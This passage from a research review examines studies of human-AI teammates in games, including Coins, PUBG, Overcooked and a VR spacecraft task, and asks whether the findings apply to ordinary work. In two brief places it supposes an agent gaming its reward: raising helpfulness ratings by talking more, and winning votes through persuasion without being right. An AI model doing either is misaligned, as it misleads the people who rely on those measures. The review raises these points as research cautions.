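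Seventeen people preferred Ethan and thirteen preferred Jude, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). In their comments, those who chose Ethan mostly talked about its scoring and survival, while those who chose Jude talked about its manner and the feeling of teamwork. Ethan left some players feeling ignored, or as if their own play made no difference to the game.

Jude was meant to be the cooperative bot, but 20 people rated Ethan as more helpful and 5 rated Jude higher. Helpfulness was also one of the better predictors of preference. 19 people preferred the bot they had rated as more helpful, and 6 preferred the other one. Friedman concluded that "helpful" was too vague. It probably meant killing enemies to some players and sticking together to others.

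The two bots differed in how they fought as well as how they cooperated. Jude's simple fighting rules made it rush straight at opponents, which some players found too aggressive. Many wished Ethan had followed them as Jude did. A bot with Ethan's aim and Jude's habit of staying close might have beaten both, and would have made a cleaner test of whether people value company in a fight.

### Warmth and competence

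Psychologists have found that people quickly judge strangers on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can achieve what they want). *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested whether these judgements also predict which AI agents people want to play with.

They used Coins, in which two players of different colours walk around a small room picking up coins. A coin is worth 1 point to whoever takes it. If the coin matches the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both players do best overall by taking only their own colour, but each is always tempted to take every coin.

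Some of the agents cared only about their own points, and others had learned to value both players' points. McKee and colleagues also made a clumsy version of each by interfering with half of its actions. They then ran three studies:

1. In the first, 101 people played 12 one-minute games and met each of the four agents three times. They rated the agent after every game, and after every two games they said which of the last two agents they preferred.
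2. In the second, 99 people did the same with 2 points added to every payoff, so that nobody could lose points.
3. In the third, 301 people each played one game with one agent. They then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone.

In all three studies, ratings of the AI teammates' warmth and competence predicted players' preferences better than the players' own scores did. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the ratings reached 0.44 in the first study and 0.24 in the third, compared with 0.36 and 0.10 for the scores. The third study is the most convincing because players had to act on their preferences.

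Warmth was the main predictor of whether people would play with an agent again. In the third study, each step up in warmth roughly doubled the odds (an odds ratio of 2.1), which would raise a 50% chance to about 68%.

Competence had a negative effect in the first two studies and no significant effect in the third. People liked the considerate agents best, and of the two selfish agents they preferred the less skilled one. McKee and colleagues hadn't expected this and leave the reason open, but the rules of Coins may explain it. A player loses two points each time a partner takes one of their coins, so a skilled selfish agent does more damage than an unskilled one.

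The result doesn't mean that people want incompetent teammates, because in a common-payoff game a teammate's skill also earns the player points. Many team games mix shared and competing interests. In *Honor of Kings*, for example, teammates win or lose together but compete for monsters and kills. A very skilled agent that keeps taking these could seem cold to its partner even while winning the match for the team.

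People reacted strongly to agents that only walked around and collected coins. Several felt guilty about taking points from the considerate ones. One participant wrote of a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character." A developer probably can't fix such dislike with a friendly voice, because people inferred the agent's intentions from what it took.

### Believing that a teammate is human

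Players may also judge the same behaviour differently if they think a person is behind it. In *Choosing human team-mates* (2011), 40 participants played a real-time cooperative game twice with an AI teammate, but were deceived into believing the teammate was human in one of the games. They much preferred the supposed human and reported more enjoyment and cooperation in that game.

The teammate behaved almost the same way in both games, so the preference must have come mostly from the label. But the result is from 2011. People now talk to AI systems every day, and they may expect different things from a teammate labeled "AI".

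Researchers later found something similar when they interviewed players of the zombie shooter *Left 4 Dead*, whom they had also deceived about their teammates. Players cared whether their teammates were human, although they couldn't always tell. They thought of computer-controlled teammates as partly human but without equal rights. A player with that attitude might feel less guilty about taking an AI teammate's share of the supplies, or leaving that teammate behind, than about doing the same to a person.

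In a 2015 experiment, players reported feeling closer to human teammates, but more competent and more absorbed in the game with computer-controlled ones. Recordings of their brain activity showed stronger activity in several frequency bands when they played with people, which the researchers took as a sign that players were thinking more about what their teammates had in mind. That interpretation is uncertain, because attention and effort affect the same bands. Still, working out what another person thinks, and perhaps worrying about their opinion, could plausibly make it harder to become absorbed in a game.

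An AI teammate can also make up for the disadvantage of being labeled an AI by being good at something. In the *Arena Breakout: Infinite* study for *F.A.C.U.L*, regular players chose playing with AI companions that take spoken orders and playing with random human teammates as the two most enjoyable options. They knew which teammates were AI, and the companions' accuracy in following orders probably helped. In another exception, Capture the Flag players rated DeepMind's agents as more collaborative than people.

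The AI label may matter less when people can't watch what each teammate does. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) used a game in which group members decided how much to contribute to a common pot and saw only the group's overall result. Participants found their teammates fair, trustworthy and cooperative whether or not one of them was labeled an AI. They felt slightly less pressure to go along with the group when it included an AI, and they saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate. In a real-time game, a player can watch a teammate's moves and interpret them based on whether they think the teammate is a human or an AI.

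### Flying a spacecraft with "Alice"

Believing that a teammate is an AI may also change how people play. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three flew a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One pilot steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed.

Ten teams were all human. In the other twelve, an experimenter who knew the task well played the speed pilot, Alice, which the researchers introduced as an advanced AI.

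The all-human teams got through significantly more rings. The gap was clear for medium and small rings but not for large ones, where there was more room for error. People who flew with Alice pressed their own controls more often than those in all-human teams, even though Alice pressed its controls about as often as human speed pilots did. They also talked less often and more briefly. Qin and colleagues think these players were trying to make up for faults they imagined in the AI, and that the extra corrections disrupted the team's coordination.

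After the first of three sessions, people rated Alice less helpful and a weaker leader than others rated human speed pilots. By the third session, this difference had almost disappeared and trust in Alice had grown. The all-human teams still did better, which a questionnaire at the end of that session would not have shown.

The teams differed in more than the label. A human speed pilot was a beginner who learned the task along with the other two. Alice was the same expert every time, trained to behave consistently. Alice also used an ordinary monitor instead of a headset and spoke through a voice changer. The people flying with Alice may have talked less because the voice was odd, or because there was little to teach Alice.

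The teams that finished may not be comparable either. Qin and colleagues excluded 1 of the 13 teams with Alice and 13 of the 23 all-human teams because participants missed sessions or equipment failed. The five all-human teams that dropped out because someone missed a session might have been less committed than those that stayed.

The study therefore shows that these teams worked less well, but not how much of that came from their members believing that Alice was an AI. To find out, the researchers could keep Alice unchanged and tell half the teams that a person was flying, much as the 2011 experiment did.

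### AI opponents in *PUBG* and playing with friends

AI players can also affect how much people play with one another. *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, a study in *Information Systems Research*, examined what happened after *PUBG: Battlegrounds* began adding AI players to some matches in 2020. The AI players were opponents rather than teammates, and the developers had made them weaker than most people. Players knew some matches included AI, but usually couldn't tell which opponents were AI until they checked the records after the match.

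The researchers followed 3,798 players for 36 weeks, from December 2019 to August 2020. They couldn't assign people to matches at random, so they used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose players who meet AI opponents go from playing four hours a week to seven, while players who meet only humans go from four to five. The first group's increase is two hours larger, and the method attributes those two hours to the AI opponents.

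*Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"* gives the calculation essentially as

$$\log y_{it}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{AI}_{it}+X_{it}+\alpha_i+\delta_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is how much player $i$ played in week $t$, and $\text{AI}_{it}$ changes from 0 to 1 when AI opponents enter that player's matches. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for each player's usual level of play, $\delta_t$ for anything that affected everyone that week, and $X_{it}$ for other measured differences. The term $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining chance variation. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the effect of the AI opponents, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

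The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* reports that people spent about 50% more time in the game and played 28% more with friends. These figures appear to be the study's $\beta_1$ coefficients, which are close to 0.50 and 0.28 in several versions of the calculation. Because the equation uses logarithms, those coefficients would mean increases of about 65% ($e^{0.5}-1$) and 32%. A different method, better suited to weeks when someone doesn't play, gives 78% more matches and 83% more matches with friends.

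The direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The increase was about 0.25 matches per player per week, or one extra match a month, and about half of the extra matches were with friends. The percentage increases are large because the average player in the sample didn't play much.

### How far to trust the *PUBG* result

Before the change, the share of matches that people played with friends followed the same trend in both groups, which supports the comparison. The results also held when the researchers compared only players who had been similar beforehand.

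The timing of the increase is a bigger worry. The share of matches played with friends jumped by about 33 percentage points in the first week with AI opponents, then stayed 8 to 11 points above its earlier level for the next eight weeks. Part of the jump is probably automatic, because people can meet AI opponents only in weeks when they play. Someone returning to *PUBG* after a break would meet AI opponents and play more for a while, even if the AI didn't cause the increase. The increase in later weeks is better evidence, but returning players could account for some of it too.

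The period also covers the first months of the pandemic. The week-by-week term removes anything that affected all players equally, and almost all players had started before lockdowns. Adjusting instead for reported COVID-19 cases in the United States lowered the estimate for playing time to 0.28, which was still clearly above zero.

They ruled out shorter queues as an explanation because waiting times didn't change significantly. Matches got about a fifth shorter, which would let people play more of them, but total playing time also rose.

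The share of matches played with friends rose by 12.8 percentage points for beginners, compared with 10.0 for more skilled players. It also rose more for people who had previously preferred random teammates (13.7 points, against 9.6 for the rest).

The researchers think players invite friends because they have become more confident. Players beat more opponents, can't tell which ones were AI, and credit the wins to their own skill, so they feel able to contribute to a team. One of the ten players interviewed said they liked AI matches with friends because there was no pressure, and that they worried about dragging the team down in human-only matches.

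The statistical evidence for this explanation is weaker than the interviews suggest. The researchers had no weekly ratings of confidence, so they used the average distance from which a player killed opponents as a proxy. They used the number of assists as a proxy for a sense of responsibility to the team. Weak opponents could raise both numbers without changing how players felt, because they are easier to hit from far away and to wear down for a teammate to kill. A short survey before and after people's first AI matches would test the idea better.

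The confidence effect might not carry over to AI teammates. Players who beat an unlabelled opponent can take the credit, but those who win beside a strong teammate they know is an AI have reason to credit the teammate instead. Unlike an AI opponent, an AI teammate can also take a friend's place on the team, and in *PUBG*'s Ally Duo mode it took the only other place. Some beginners might practise with Ally until they feel ready to play with friends, while others might stop asking friends to play. Ally's survey asked whether players would recommend it, which doesn't show whether they played with friends more or less. Krafton could check by comparing how often the same people teamed up with friends before and after the beta.

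## What cooperative games can show about AI that works with people

Krafton wants to know whether people like playing with Ally. Many researchers who study cooperative games have a broader aim. They hope to learn how to build human-compatible AI, meaning AI that does what people want and works well with them despite their mistakes and odd habits. OpenAI drew a hopeful lesson about this from its mixed *Dota 2* teams.

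### The case for studying games

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a research programme on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. They think cooperation depends on four things, which they illustrate with self-driving cars. A car needs to understand others, for example whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. It needs to communicate, as when a police officer waves it through a junction. Sometimes it needs to make a believable commitment, because another driver may let it into a lane only if it is sure to move on. And drivers as a group need institutions, such as well-designed congestion charges. (The paper led to a $15 million foundation for this research, according to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.)

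Dafoe and colleagues thought that AI researchers had focused too much on pure competition. About 10–15% of machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent work were to work on purely competitive situations, compared with 2–4% in economics and other multi-agent research. Hanabi and Overcooked give an agent a chance to learn to cooperate, which two-player zero-sum games don't.

Games also have practical advantages for research. An agent that keeps walking into someone in a virtual kitchen doesn't injure anyone. The game's log records who did what, which can be hard to work out in an office, and researchers can repeat a partnership or restart a game from the moment it went wrong. The players are also real people who want things the score doesn't measure, such as highlights or a loyal teammate.

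*The Richest Paradigm You're Not Using* (Munneke and Corbett, 2026) recommends commercial games for studying human attention and decision-making. People who play for fun are already motivated to try hard, and everyone who plays a given map faces the same demands. But outside researchers can't see the game's internal data, so they rely on screen recordings, eye tracking and reaction times. They therefore often have to choose between motivated players in a commercial game and exact records in a research version like Overcooked-AI, while a studio such as Tencent or Krafton can have both.

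Another advantage of popular games is that researchers can easily find people who already know how to play them, as *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) notes of *Minecraft*. In an unfamiliar game, some of the apparent improvement in teamwork may just be people learning the controls.

### Known scores, low stakes and the option to quit

The most serious limit of these games is that their designers usually give the agent the right goal. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a person and an AI that is supposed to serve them, from "horizontal" coordination among parties with their own interests. If the AI already has the same goal as its user, the two have a purely common interest, and a common-payoff game starts from this point. Doing well in Overcooked shows that an agent can coordinate, but not that it could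 work out what a patient or an employer wants.

Assistance games hide the goal from the AI, but the researchers still know it and can score the result. *The Participation Game* (Kennedy and Phillips, 2023) proposes a competitive word game in which the players decide which answers count. Each player thinks of words that fit a set of categories, and a majority vote settles disputes. An approved word earns 2 points if nobody else wrote it and 1 if somebody did. This is closer than assistance games to ordinary life, where people argue about what a good result is. But the rule that votes earn points isn't hidden from the AI, so it could learn to be persuasive without being right.

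Because of this limit, we may learn more from failures in games than from successes. An agent that can't work with people when it knows the goal will probably struggle even more when it also has to discover the goal.

The low stakes of games mainly weaken conclusions about trust. A player who follows an AI teammate into an ambush loses only a match, so they risk little by trusting it or testing it. A nurse who follows an AI's bad advice could harm a patient. The nurse might check the advice more carefully than a player would, or might be too busy to check it at all, and a game can't show which.

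Satisfaction and long-term harm are harder to judge from games because players can quit. Surveys tend to miss players who left because they felt useless. An employee, however, may have to keep using an AI that a manager chose. If the AI makes most of the decisions, the employee could lose skills over several years, which a study of 20 matches can't detect.

Testing strangers may exaggerate some problems and miss others. Colleagues have months to get used to an AI's odd habits, so clashing conventions may matter less at work than in a first game, but they also have time to become too reliant on it. Hughes and Habli point out that scoring goals with an AI in a video game involves the same types of task as piloting an aircraft with one. But one of the six characteristics they use to distinguish teams is how long a team exists, which can be a single match or many years.

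Many studies, in games and elsewhere, are also very small. *CREW* (2024) notes that most earlier research on human-AI teams tested fewer than ten people, often fewer than five, and that some of those people were the researchers themselves.

### Five weeks with an AI teammate

Most game studies last one session, so they can't show how a partnership develops. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 teams of undergraduates who solved problems with the same AI teammate, Alex Ivy, once a week for five weeks. Of the 50 students who took part, 48 let the researchers use their data. Each session involved about ten minutes of text chat, followed by a survey and a spoken reflection.

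Alex, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided when to speak. The researchers randomly assigned it one of two roles in each team. In nine teams it had a cognitive role, questioning quick agreement and raising perspectives nobody had considered. In the other eight it had a supportive role, inviting quiet students to contribute and acknowledging ideas others had ignored, but it couldn't propose solutions.

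The software limited Alex to roughly 30% of the turns so that it wouldn't crowd out the students. In a team of three students and one AI, an equal share would be 25%, so Alex could still take slightly more turns than the average student. Both versions had the same limit, so the study can't show what effect a larger or smaller share would have had.

Students seemed to adapt their language straight away. From the first session, they used more social language with the supportive version of Alex than with the cognitive version, and this difference didn't grow. The evidence for the difference is fairly weak (p = 0.095). There is much clearer evidence that students expressed less agreement and used less social language with Alex than with one another.

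Students' ratings of how helpful Alex was rose in sessions where it said more and fell where it said less. Their trust in AI before the course did not predict these ratings. This is encouraging for game studies because it suggests that people judge an agent by how it behaves, not by what they already thought of AI. But using such ratings as a reward is risky, because an agent could raise them by talking more. Because Alex's share of the conversation was limited, the study can't show how much talk would have been too much.

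Students rated the supportive Alex much less helpful than the cognitive version in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But teams with the supportive Alex went from rating their own teamwork lower than the other teams did to rating it higher (p = 0.015), and the words in their spoken reflections also became more positive. After only one session, the cognitive version would have looked better on both helpfulness and teamwork.

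It isn't clear that the supportive Alex caused the improvement. It may have gradually drawn quieter students in, or the students may have bonded over an irritating teammate. Teams that found Alex less helpful did improve more (a correlation of 0.64). Every team had an AI, so the study can't show whether either version was better than none. Nixon and colleagues also changed how Alex worked after the first session and lost the third session to a technical fault. They treat the reversal as a pattern that needs a new test.

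The four analysed sessions total only about 40 minutes of chat. Krafton's testers, who played dozens of matches each, probably spent far longer with Ally. Short contact is therefore a weakness of how researchers usually run game studies, and they could fix it while still using games.

### How people treat an AI that performs like a person

Results from human teams would be little use for designing AI partners if people behaved completely differently with an AI than with a person. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared how people respond to AI and human partners, and combined the results of 146. In each study, the AI and the human partner performed equally well.

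They measured each difference with Hedges' $g$, which is essentially

$$g\approx\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}}-\bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average response to each kind of partner and $s$ is how much individuals typically vary. A negative value means a lower response to the AI. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large.

| Response | Difference ($g$) | 95% interval |
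| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Trust that people report | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
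| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

The first row means that someone with a human partner would be more generous than someone with an AI partner about 68% of the time, if responses follow a bell curve. The last four differences are close to zero. People worked about as well with an AI as with a person and relied on it about as much, but they were less kind to it and thought less of it.

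Across the studies Zhou and colleagues covered, believing that a partner is an AI made almost no difference to task performance on average. This makes it less likely that the AI label alone explains why teams in the spacecraft study did worse with the supposed AI pilot Alice. However, Zhou and colleagues covered only pairs, and Alice flew in teams of three.

How much people like an AI partner depends on the setting. The gap was largest in games (−0.83), smaller in customer service (−0.59), and not significant in teaching or conversation. An AI tutor tested in a game might therefore seem less likeable than it would in a classroom. Only four of the studies used games, though, and these included economic games about dividing money, which are not much like *PUBG*.

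Playing a match with an AI is probably a better guide to working with one than reading a description of it. In one comparison, people rated the AI well below a human on qualities such as empathy and rapport when they only imagined an interaction (−0.71), but the difference disappeared when they actually interacted with a partner (0.08).

The review has two large gaps. None of its studies used generative AI, and most covered a single meeting. Matching the partners' performance also removes a common reason an AI teammate dominates, which is that it plays much better than the person.

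### One design rule in a kitchen and a code editor

The most direct test of whether findings transfer from games to ordinary work would use the same agent, or at least the same design rule, in both. Such studies are very rare. The closest example involves empowerment, which is a person's influence over what happens next. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used empowerment as a reward in Overcooked. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) then adapted the idea for an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types.

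They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing something predictable, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop when a real decision comes up. To find these stopping points, a language model calculates how likely each next stretch of an existing program is. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch of $i$ tokens for which

$$-\log\hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{code so far})<\eta$$

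where $\hat\pi$ is the model's estimate and $\eta$ sets how predictable the stretch must be. Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, each given the ones before. The first two together have a probability of 0.72, and all three 0.072. If the cut-off is 0.5, the assistant learns to write two tokens and leave the third to the programmer.

Eighteen people tried to solve a programming problem, spending 15 minutes with the empowerment assistant and 15 minutes with an ordinary one limited to short suggestions. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more (one-sided p = 0.015). It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's, and deleted less of what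 they had accepted.

If accepted suggestions were of average length, a rough estimate from these figures is that the empowerment assistant wrote about 730 characters per person and the ordinary one about 1,700. Most people preferred the empowerment assistant, even though by this estimate it wrote less than half as much.

This is good evidence that leaving decisions to the person can be popular outside games. It is weaker evidence for empowerment itself, because people may have liked the suggestions only because they were shorter. All the problems came from competitive programming, where the goal is as clear as in a game. The Overcooked experiment had no human players, so we can't check whether players' preferences would have predicted the programmers'.

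A better test would use perhaps ten language-model agents that can play a cooperative game and help edit a document. The same people would work with every agent in both settings and rank the agents in each. If the two rankings largely agreed, developers could use the game to reject bad partners early. Otherwise, even an excellent game result would be little evidence that an agent would be a good partner at work.

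### Which findings are likely to carry over

Practice with similar partners leaves an AI unprepared for people, and this is the finding most likely to apply outside games. Dafoe and colleagues describe self-driving cars that did well with other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, who might inch forward at a junction. Overcooked agents similarly kept walking into people coming the other way. The size of the problem depends on the setting, as it depended on the kitchen's layout in Overcooked.

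The warning about team scores should also apply outside games, mostly because a team score combines everyone's contributions. A report that an AI wrote and a person signed can be excellent without showing what the person contributed. Researchers can find that out without a game, because other software can also keep exact records. Ellis and colleagues' editor, for example, logged every accepted suggestion and typed character.

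Players' wish for something to do is more specific to games. The virtual-reality companion spoiled the fun by solving the whole puzzle, but the same behaviour might delight someone filing expenses. The programmers may have wanted a restrained assistant for a different reason, since a wrong guess in a long block of code takes time to find and fix. Developers would have to ask which parts of a job people want to keep, and why.

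Trade-offs between winning and enjoyment in games shouldn't be applied to other settings without a separate justification. *Honor of Kings* players liked an agent that brought them more highlights and perhaps slightly fewer wins, but a hospital couldn't accept slightly worse results for patients in exchange for doctors enjoying their work more. Rankings of training methods are even less likely to hold outside games, since they already change from one *Overcooked* kitchen to the next.

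Researchers can also learn little about bargaining, deception or broken promises from common-payoff games, because teammates who share a score have no reason to cheat one another. An AI at work may act for one person while dealing with others who want something else. Games with mixed interests, such as Coins, are better for studying such situations.
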